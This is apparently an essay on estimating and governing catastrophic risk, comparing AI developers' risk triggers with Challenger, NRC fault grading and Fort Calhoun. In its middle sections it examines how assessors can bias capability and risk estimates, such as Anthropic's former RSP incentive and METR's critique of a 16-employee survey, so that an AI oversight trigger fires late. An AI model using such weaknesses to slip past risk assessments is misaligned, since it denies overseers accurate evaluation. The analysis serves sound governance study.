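If nobody can check an estimate, its users should at least allow for its being mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out how in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as their main example. Physicists had argued that the chance of the particle accelerator destroying the Earth was minuscule. Ord and his co-authors pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster *given that the argument is sound*. The probability of disaster as a whole is

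P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an assessor claims a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that her argument contains a serious error, and the risk would be 1% if it did. The possibility of error adds 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, which makes the total risk about a hundred times her claim. If she refined her argument until it gave one in a trillion, the total would barely change. An estimate can't credibly be lower than the chance that its reasoning is wrong multiplied by the risk in that case.

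The same calculation matters for less extreme figures. Suppose a risk model gives 0.1% a year, but the risk would be 5% if the model had missed something important. If there is a 10% chance that it has, the overall risk is 0.59%. If the chance is 20%, the overall risk is 1.08%, enough to set off a 1% trigger. Changing the model's estimate from 0.1% to 0.05% wouldn't affect the decision in either case, so assessors should spend their time on how likely the model is to be wrong.

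Someone has to supply the two extra numbers, and they are at least as hard to check as the original estimate. An opponent of the developer could make any activity look dangerous by choosing a high number for the risk if the argument is wrong. The reasonable choice is the risk one would have assumed without the argument, which is very low for most activities but not for a technology that experts consider potentially catastrophic.

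Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can also lower an estimate. If an argument puts the risk that AI will kill everyone at 50%, but has a 40% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%, the total risk is about 30%. The correction pulls extreme estimates, whether high or low, toward what one would have believed without the argument.

### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that a single probability is the wrong way to report uncertainty about AI risk. Some uncertainty comes from randomness, such as which side of a die will come up, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the sides. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly epistemic and that a single probability doesn't show how much ignorance there is.

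His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. He proposes reporting two quantities alongside the probability.

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You know of one star on six sides, so your Belief in a star is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

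Judging by the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die you haven't seen. If you had seen every side, the probability, Belief and Plausibility would be equal.

Lohn suggests recording three numbers for an expert on AI risk: her certainty that a catastrophe will happen, her certainty that it won't, and her ignorance. The three add up to 1. He calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. A stated 25% could therefore mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, from an expert who thinks she has all the relevant evidence, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, from one who has almost none. The Plausibility of catastrophe, which is the first number plus the third, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

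Lohn applies this to the 250-fold disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned group. In principle, both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The skeptics would reach their 0.1% estimate by adding strong evidence against catastrophe (49.95%), and the concerned group would reach 25% by having almost no such evidence (0.15%). Lohn doesn't claim that either group meant this, since nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

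These questions would show a developer whether its assessors have evidence of safety or merely lack evidence of danger. Combining the answers is harder. Lohn uses the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and shows that the combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
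|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, with each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |

Yager's rule counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's removes it and scales up what is left. Neither rule suits experts who have read the same papers, so Lohn recommends a third method for them. He acknowledges that the choice of rule is a serious shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are, like probabilities, "attempts to quantify the unknowable". They might even be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had less practice with them, but nobody could check this because there are too few catastrophes to score them against.

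### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of confidence that they should update on new evidence, object that a decision still needs one number. Suppose someone offers you a ticket that pays $6 if the die shows a star. The ticket is worth $1 if you use Belief and $4 if you use Plausibility. If the price is $2.50, buying or refusing it implies a view about the hidden sides, and a Bayesian states that view. If she expects the hidden sides to resemble the visible ones, the probability of a star is 1/3, so the ticket is worth $2 and she refuses. If she gives each hidden side an even chance of having a star, the probability is 5/12 and the ticket is worth exactly $2.50.

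An assessor can also use probability to describe her ignorance. One assessor may be confident that the annual risk is 1%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1.99%. Both give 1% as their overall figure and should make the same decision today. The second would learn far more from further research, so she should report the spread as well. Judea Pearl, who formalized Bayesian networks and often criticizes Belief and Plausibility, grants that they "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". That is a good reason to include them in a report, but whether a trigger has been met is a yes-or-no question.

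A rule that used Belief alone would treat everything unknown as safe, and one that used Plausibility would treat it all as catastrophic. A rule between these extremes would count some fraction of the ignorance as danger. For the expert who assigned 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to no catastrophe and 0.996 to ignorance, counting 1% of the ignorance gives a risk of 1.1%. For Lohn's hypothetical skeptic, whose ignorance is 0.5, counting 2% gives 1.05%. Under a limit of 1% for the period they were asked about, both estimates would require action at almost the same weight on the unknown, although the stated probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

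## How a stake in the outcome distorts an estimate

The weight an assessor gives to unknown risks can decide whether a developer has to act, and no later event will show whether the assessor chose it well. If the developer pays her salary, she may choose a low weight without noticing why.

### Bias without lying

Motivated reasoning means reaching, often unknowingly, the conclusion that suits one's interests. Someone who does this believes the figure she gives, so the threat of punishment is less likely to deter her than it would a liar, and a leaked memo can't show that she knew the true figure. She may never make an error that a reviewer could point to. Suppose ten of her test results suggest high risk and ten suggest low risk, and four in each group contain a flaw that she would find if she looked. If she checks only the results that suggest high risk, because she would rather not believe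 them, she rightly discards four and keeps six that suggest high risk and ten that suggest low risk. Checking all 20 would have left six on each side.

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff measured this kind of bias with 98 business students. The students all read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a car driver over a road accident. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating a settlement, each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and the researchers rewarded accurate guesses. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, the motorcyclist's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's.

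The students probably believed what they wrote, since a distorted guess would have reduced their reward. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, as in the example of the 20 test results. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier version of the experiment in which some students learned their role only after reading the file and making their guess. The researchers expected less bias in that group because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

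Babcock and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts have the same bias as students, who might be easier to sway. An assessor of catastrophic AI risk has even less chance than the lawyers of discovering that she is biased, because they hear verdicts and she has no such outcome to check her estimates against.

### The Space Shuttle

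The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. At the managers' rate, the chance of losing two or more would be about 1 in 20,000 even over 1,000 flights, far more than the shuttles ever made.

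The managers could have consulted the long record of solid-fuel rockets, in which a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials dismissed the comparison, arguing that those rockets had carried no crew and that on a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

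He also collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who estimated | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Technical training alone doesn't explain the order of the estimates. The manufacturer's engineers gave a figure about 33 times lower than NASA's engineers did, and the independent consultant gave the highest. Four estimates are too few to prove that a stake in the outcome caused the differences, but they fit that explanation.

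Feynman's account of how NASA approved flights shows how officials can defend such figures despite contrary evidence. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one of the rubber seals in a booster rocket to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when someone cut it to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

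As with the booster seals, people loosened the rules for the engines' turbine blades until the hardware passed. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked blade as a failure, and lets a part run for only half as long as two samples have run without cracking. NASA ended up with a limit of 1,375 seconds, even though inspectors had already found a crack in a blade that had run that long. Some then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman noted that keeping the limit high was important because *Challenger*'s flight would bring one engine very close to it. The engines worked perfectly on that flight, and the accident came from the booster seals.

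Feynman left open whether the managers were lying. In his conclusion, quoted on the blog Laboratorium (2003), he said they may have "sincerely believed" their figure, which would have shown an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers. The distinction matters for anyone designing a rule, because penalties for false statements would not have changed the mind of a manager who thought he was telling the truth.

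### When a high estimate is expensive

A trigger adds to this pressure because one answer has consequences the company would rather avoid. A chief executive can bias the result without asking for a low number, by ordering a second look whenever the estimate is above 1% and accepting it whenever it is below. If each honest assessment independently has a 40% chance of coming out below 1%, a company that allows itself up to three attempts will get the answer it wants 78% of the time.

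In February 2026, Anthropic cited this kind of pressure when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that this gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

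Holden Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. He has described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable calls. He also describes a wide gray zone in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. Motivated reasoning can most easily sway an estimate there, because the evidence doesn't settle the question.

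The argument is convenient for Anthropic, which no longer has to keep a burdensome promise. It is also embarrassing for a developer to admit, because it casts doubt on the risk assessments made under the old rules. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. The old policy had an exception for when competitors lacked similar safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used the exception, the pressure on its risk assessments would have shifted to its estimate of marginal risk, which they argue it would have had an incentive to call small even when it wasn't.

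Anthropic's conduct since then fits its argument. In August 2026, it raised its rating of misalignment risk. It also disclosed a lapse in its protections against biological weapons, which led it to believe that similar problems it didn't know about were more likely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But its models had also become more capable and it had more incidents to report, so it might have admitted the same things under the old policy.

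### Whether a cheaper response helps

Shifting research toward safety costs a developer much less than a pause. The hypothetical developer's capabilities research would continue at about 82% of its former speed. Suppose a quarter without any capabilities research would cost it $5 billion, and a partial slowdown costs a proportional amount. Shifting for a quarter would then cost $900 million. The temptation to shade the estimate is less than a fifth as large as with a pause, but $900 million is still a good reason to have the estimate rechecked.

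The developer can also shift its research toward safety whenever it has to. Karnofsky thinks public commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that Anthropic could not have put some of the old policy's safeguards in place without pausing, potentially for years. Defending a model against theft by a state-backed program is hard, but a company can reassign its chips in days, so it has less need to deny that the trigger for a shift has been met.

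Some of the pressure on the estimate would shift to how the company classifies its research. The company could accept an honest estimate of 1.1% and then relabel capabilities projects as safety research. People who rely on the estimate would be better off than if the company had distorted it, but safety research would still suffer. A response that demands little of the company also makes it easier to agree on a low limit, so the company would be tempted to distort the estimate more often, though less strongly.

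Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. A minimum that applies at every level of risk puts no pressure on assessors, because no estimate can change it. If the hypothetical developer always used at least 25% of its research chips for safety, going up to 40% would slow its capabilities research by about 11% instead of 18%. Its capabilities research would be slower in ordinary times, but the risk estimate would have less effect on it.

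### People who gain from a high number

Some people benefit from a high estimate. A nonprofit that works on AI safety may find it easier to raise money when donors are frightened, and a researcher who has spent ten years on alignment would not want to learn that the problem was minor. Critics accuse developers of exaggerating the danger, both to advertise how powerful their models are and to win rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The second motive is less plausible for rules that don't apply to smaller developers, such as SB 53's extra duties.

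A stake can be moral as well as financial. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society, partly because staying in business puts it in a position to do beneficial things. An employee who believes this has a moral reason to hope that the risk is low, even if she owns no shares.

These opposing biases don't cancel out, because the two sides have unequal access to the evidence. A developer has its internal test results and usually writes the first estimate, while most critics see only what it publishes. A stake in the outcome also affects how much one can learn from hearing an estimate, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

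Suppose a developer would announce a high risk 50% of the time if the risk was high, but only 2% of the time if it was low. Its announcement should multiply a reader's odds of high risk by 25. If a campaign group would raise the alarm 99% of the time when the risk was high and 90% of the time when it was low, its alarm should multiply those odds by only 1.1. But if the group said the risk was low, the odds of low risk should rise tenfold. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight, though it isn't always clear what that interest is. A safety researcher who warns about her employer's models may lower the value of her shares but increase her team's budget.

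### A survey of 16 employees

The February report also gave a "very low" rating to the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this rating on its judgment that the model was far from able to do all the necessary work, but its automated tests could no longer establish that. The model had completed or nearly completed most of the tasks in one set of tests. In another, it scored 0.613. Anthropic felt able to rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher only if it scored below 0.6, so the result left that possibility open without showing that the model was equivalent.

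Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with better tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of the 16 thought it could. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the rating.

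The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance of automating an entry-level researcher's job within three months, they would all have ticked that box. Anthropic could then have reported the same result, even though a 40% chance is not reassuring.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them ended up in the lowest category. The fifth never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, in a way that made the model look weaker, but Anthropic could not have learned this by following up only on high answers.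 Checking only the unwelcome results can distort an estimate even when nobody intends to deceive.

The wording also leaned toward a low answer. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out. The table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample minor issues individually. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. It was more concerned about the answer options and about whether employees can judge AI's effect on their work at all, which its own experiments with software developers had led it to doubt. It also objected that AI could dramatically speed up research without replacing researchers entirely, for instance by running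 all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but its method would have produced the same conclusion about a considerably more capable model, so a trigger that used this method would go off late.

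In correspondence with METR, Anthropic defended its handling of the fifth employee, saying this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to make clear that this person never directly answered, and to add that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements in tools. The report would then describe the survey more accurately, but the answer options and the one-sided follow-up would remain the same. Anthropic had warned that it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

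### Remedies

The simplest remedy, warning assessors about the bias, may not work. Babcock and colleagues report that it had no effect in their earlier experiments. People who heard about the bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune. Writing an essay about the other side's point of view didn't help either, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*. Similarly, the skeptics and the concerned group understood each other's arguments but barely changed their estimates.

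Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked better. When Babcock and colleagues gave this instruction to 23 pairs, the gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676, compared with $21,783 for the pairs who didn't get it. Of the pairs given the instruction, 96% settled, compared with 65% of the others. With so few pairs, the remaining gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about $17,000, and Loewenstein himself later said only that the exercise helped a bit. But it takes little effort, and a developer's assessors could list the main reasons their estimate might be too low before they choose a number.

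With *paired opponents*, one team argues that the risk is above the limit, another argues that it is below, and a third party decides. Each team has a motive to find the flaws that the other would rather overlook, so between them they check all 20 test results. The third party shouldn't simply average the two estimates, because the average is accurate only if both sides are equally biased, and a team can shift it by taking a more extreme position. Both teams also need the same access to evidence. Everyone in the experiment read the same 27 pages, but outside critics of a developer usually see far less evidence than its own staff.

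*Published reasoning* lets people with no formal role find the flaws. It has to include the raw material as well as the argument. Anthropic disclosed the five employees' first answers in a separate document about the model, but METR learned about the survey's wording and the missing answer only through private correspondence. A developer could publish the questions, the answer options, and everyone's answers before and after any follow-up, without naming anyone or revealing much sensitive information. It could also publish its working engineers' estimates next to those of its managers. At NASA, that would have exposed a thousandfold disagreement before the *Challenger* disaster. Some staff would write more cautiously if they knew outsiders would read their answers, so the survey would have to be anonymous even to management.

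*Outside assessors* don't lose money when the estimate is high, but they may depend on the developer for access, payment or permission to publish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. The company can also decide whether a review takes place. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

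A developer that chooses its own assessor can bias the estimate even when every assessor is honest. If ten qualified firms would give estimates between 0.3% and 3%, the developer can hire the one at 0.3% every year, and the firms will notice that the lowest estimate gets the work. A regulator could instead assign firms at random and pay them from a levy on all developers. It would need enough expertise of its own to question their work, which is difficult when the company knows the product best. The US aviation regulator found this when it relied on Boeing's employees for part of the safety certification of the 737 MAX.

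Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, which makes underestimating the risk expensive. But it can discourage honest record-keeping. If a company writes down an estimate of 3% and goes ahead, lawyers will show that estimate to a jury, whereas a company that never made one can say it didn't know. A liability law would work better if developers also had a duty to make estimates, and if courts counted it in a developer's favor when it recorded an honest high estimate and then shifted its research as promised.

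If a developer buys insurance against a catastrophe, the insurer loses money when the risk estimate is too low. Suppose the developer's models carry a 1% annual risk of causing $100 billion in damage. An insurer that covered all of it would pay out $1 billion a year on average. If it believed the developer's claim that the risk was 0.1% and charged $100 million a year, it would lose $900 million a year on average, so it has a strong reason to investigate the claim. An insurer might prefer to exaggerate the risk and charge more, but competitors could then undercut it.

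This works only for harms that the insurer could pay for. If it has $10 billion in assets, it can't pay out more than that, however much damage the models do. At the real risk of 1% a year, its expected loss is then $100 million a year, the same as the premium it would charge if it believed the developer's estimate of 0.1%. It therefore has no financial reason to find out that the real risk is ten times higher than the developer's estimate.

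## Risk limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used estimated probabilities of disaster for decades, and their limits are far below the hypothetical developer's 1% a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has the closest existing equivalent to a trigger. When its inspectors find a fault at a reactor, the NRC estimates how much the fault raised the chance of an accident, and that estimate largely determines how closely it supervises the plant afterward.

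### Core damage and the US safety goals

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts. Core damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per year of running one reactor. At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a country with 100 reactors would average one core damage accident every 100 years. Core damage doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant, because the containment building around the reactor may hold the radioactive material in. Analysts calculate core damage frequency with event trees and fault trees.

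The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. They start from the principle that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Two numerical objectives make this more precise. For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first objective allows an annual risk of 1 in 2 million.

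The core damage frequency that many people associate with these goals, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, appeared in a trial version of the policy in 1983. The commissioners left it out of the 1986 policy, then brought it back in 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention. They refused to make it a licensing standard because they considered the uncertainties in the estimates too large, so a plant with an estimated frequency of 2 in 10,000 doesn't lose its license for exceeding the benchmark. If plants that obey all the rules miss the goals as a group, the NRC has a reason to change the rules.

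Most industries compare each risk estimate directly with a limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead uses its safety goals to work out which safety measures to require. Koessler and colleagues see this as a model for AI, where a company could use a risk threshold to decide where to set its capability thresholds. Even when the NRC considers a change at a single plant, the estimated risk is one of five considerations, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The plant must also comply with the regulations, keep its safety margins, monitor the results, and preserve defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one.

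The NRC had less success with a limit on the accidents that matter most to the public. In its 1986 policy, it proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". The staff worked on a definition for years, then concluded in 1993 that, at that frequency, any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The commissioners let them stop.

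*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a collection of safety limits from many industries, lists a core damage frequency limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the United States and Japan, and 1 in 100,000 for France, Russia, Finland and Canada. A 1% annual trigger for AI would be 100 to 1,000 times higher than these limits, although core damage at one reactor is a much smaller harm than an AI catastrophe under most definitions.

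### The British bands

Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. Koessler and colleagues report that this risk is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under British law, the operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

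Suppose a new safety valve would halve the annual risk of death for each of 1,000 neighbors, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000, for 20 years. It would prevent 0.2 expected deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. A company would probably have to buy the valve if it cost £600,000, even though that is more than the benefit, but not if it cost £20 million.

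This duty reduces the temptation to distort an estimate. If the hypothetical developer had to take every reasonable precaution within a middle band of risk, it would have to do nearly the same safety work at an estimated risk of 0.9% as at 1.1%. But the duty requires someone to know how much a precaution reduces risk, which is easier to work out for a valve than for AI safety research.

### How the NRC grades a fault

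The NRC introduced its grading system in 2000. The current version of the *Significance Determination Process* (2026) applies to faults caused by a plant owner's poor performance. If a pump breaks because the owner never wrote an adequate maintenance procedure, the lack of an adequate procedure is the finding and the broken pump is its consequence. The NRC then estimates how much the consequence raised the plant's core damage frequency above its normal level.

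The estimate depends on how long the fault lasted. Suppose a broken pump raises the core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 a year while it is out of service. The added probability of core damage is 1 in 10,000 if the pump is out for a year, about 1 in 120,000 if it is out for a month, and about 1 in 1.2 million if it is out for three days. Each of these cases would get a different grade.

The NRC uses colors as grades. The table lists them with the usual responses, which the NRC sets out in a separate guide called the Action Matrix.

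| Grade | Increase in core damage frequency per year | What one such finding leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | The owner fixes the problem, and the NRC keeps to its normal inspections |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | The owner analyzes the cause, and the NRC does an extra inspection |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | The owner also examines its safety culture, the NRC checks how far the problem extends, and a senior regional official meets the owner in public |
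| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The owner hires outsiders to assess its safety culture and answers to the commissioners, and the NRC inspects much more widely and considers ordering a shutdown |

Most findings have little effect. In November 2026, for example, the NRC's *Seabrook Station* (2026) reported three Green findings from a quarter's inspections at a plant in New Hampshire. Findings can also add up, so three White findings in the same area of safety trigger the same response as one Yellow, and several Yellows trigger the same response as one Red.

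An inspector makes the first assessment. If the finding might be worse than Green, a panel of NRC officials chooses a preliminary color, and the owner can contest it in writing or at a public meeting. The panel then makes a final decision, which the owner can appeal. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

Above these grades is a category for unacceptable performance, in which the NRC orders the plant to shut down. The NRC bases its milder responses on probabilities, but it relies on officials' judgment for this one. It orders a shutdown when it no longer has reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public.

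Several features of this system would be useful in a trigger for AI. The limits are a factor of ten apart, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is at most one grade off, and the mistake leads only to some unnecessary inspection or a missed one. The invented developer has a single limit, so a small error near it can move 30,000 chips. Because its response is moderate and reversible, the NRC lets officials grade a finding with more uncertainty than they could accept in a licensing decision. If better information later changes the grade, they adjust the rest of the response.

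The NRC also makes it hard for a plant to leave the most serious of these categories. After a Red finding, the NRC records what the owner has promised to do and supervises the plant closely until inspectors have confirmed the results, even if every original finding is closed. It may keep some of the extra oversight for up to two years after that. A similar rule would keep the hypothetical developer from switching back and forth when its risk estimate hovers around 1%.

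The number is easier to estimate than a plant's whole risk, because errors in parts of the model that the fault doesn't affect cancel out. For example, an analyst's error about earthquakes doesn't affect the grade for a flood barrier, but an error about floods has its full effect.

### Sandbags at Fort Calhoun

The Fort Calhoun nuclear plant stood beside the Missouri River in Nebraska. Its plan for a severe flood was to stack sandbags on top of its steel floodgates to protect the plant from water up to 1,014 feet above sea level. According to an NRC review of the case, the staff couldn't demonstrate this when inspectors asked, because the tops of the gates were too narrow for enough sandbags to hold back four feet of water. In 2010 the NRC graded the finding Yellow.

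The owner, the Omaha Public Power District, disputed the grade. Neither side could claim that the sandbags would have worked, so much of the argument was about what the staff would have done instead. If they were likely to notice the problem in time and improvise another barrier, the sandbag plan mattered less. The NRC wouldn't assume this. In a passage quoted by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, it pointed to the owner's "hesitance to consider other methods" of protecting the plant, and said it wasn't clear that anyone would try another method until the water had broken through. It also doubted that the owner could get pumps locally during a flood, when others would want them too.

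This assumption alone can change the grade, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both sides agree that a flood rising above the gates comes once in 10,000 years and damages the core unless the staff improvise successfully. If the staff would fail 40% of the time, the sandbag problem adds 1 in 25,000 a year to the core damage frequency, which is Yellow. If they would fail 5% of the time, it adds 1 in 200,000, which is White.

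The NRC sometimes lowers a grade. In June 2010, part of the system that shuts down Fort Calhoun's reactor in an emergency failed. According to a letter in the NRC's *Fort Calhoun Station* file, the agency gave the failure a preliminary grade of Yellow in May 2011 and lowered it to a final White later that year.

The Yellow grade for the sandbags called for an extra inspection. A regional official told the commissioners in an NRC hearing that the plant was still preparing for it in 2011. The Missouri then flooded, and water surrounded the plant from June to September, peaking at about 1,007 feet. That was too low for the plant to need the sandbags, so the flood didn't test the NRC's estimate.

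An electrical fire on June 7, unrelated to the sandbags, exposed a worse problem. KIOS's *NRC Confirms Serious Safety Threat Findings at Fort Calhoun Station* (2012) reported ten months after the fire that the NRC had graded the problem Red and that the owner had accepted the finding. The plant had shut down for refueling in April 2011, and by the time of the report it was under a special form of oversight that the NRC had not used on any plant for almost ten years. According to the NRC, normal oversight resumed in March 2015.

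The system found a serious weakness before a flood exposed it, and the regulator stood by an unwelcome grade. But the process was slow. The NRC allows itself 255 days for one grade, and in Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, a developer's compute would grow 2.6-fold in that time.

Critics have also questioned whether the extra oversight improves plants fast enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a longtime critic of the industry's safety record, calculated that nearly 20% of US reactors had spent at least 40% of the system's first decade above the lowest level of oversight. It concluded that the system wasn't effective, because an effective one would correct problems quickly. The figure could also mean that the NRC was right not to release plants early, but it does show that triggering a response doesn't ensure that the risk falls.

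### Predicted and observed accidents

The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. US reactors have since run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and had one core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the study's rate, the expected number of melts in that time is 0.25 and the chance of at least one is 22%, so the accident doesn't refute the estimate. The record is also too short to confirm it, because one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate from 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year.

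The worldwide record looks worse. By the end of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's reactors had run for about 14,400 reactor-years, and three major accidents had destroyed five reactor cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year had applied to all reactors, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.7, and the chance of three or more about 4%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the study analyzed two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Still, a regulator who applied the estimate worldwide would have been too optimistic.

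The study was better at identifying and ranking dangers than at estimating their total risk. Regulators had worried most about a large pipe breaking, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island began with minor equipment failures and a valve that stuck open, and the operators then misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. A review committee had already concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated the uncertainties in its estimates.

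Another weakness, exposed by the Fukushima accident, was that analysts usually calculated core damage frequency one reactor at a time, as though each accident would be separate. At Fukushima, a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for disabled the backup power of several reactors at once. If three reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a given year, the chance that all three do is 1 in a trillion if the accidents are independent, but it can be close to 1 in 10,000 if they have a common cause.

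Since accidents are so rare, the NRC also counts near misses, which it calls accident sequence precursors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that 17 of 458 candidate events qualified in fiscal year 2013. Seventeen events a year provide much more information than one core melt in half a century. However, analysts judge how close each event came to an accident with the same kind of model they want to check, so if the model omits a way an accident could happen, the near-miss data may not reveal the omission.

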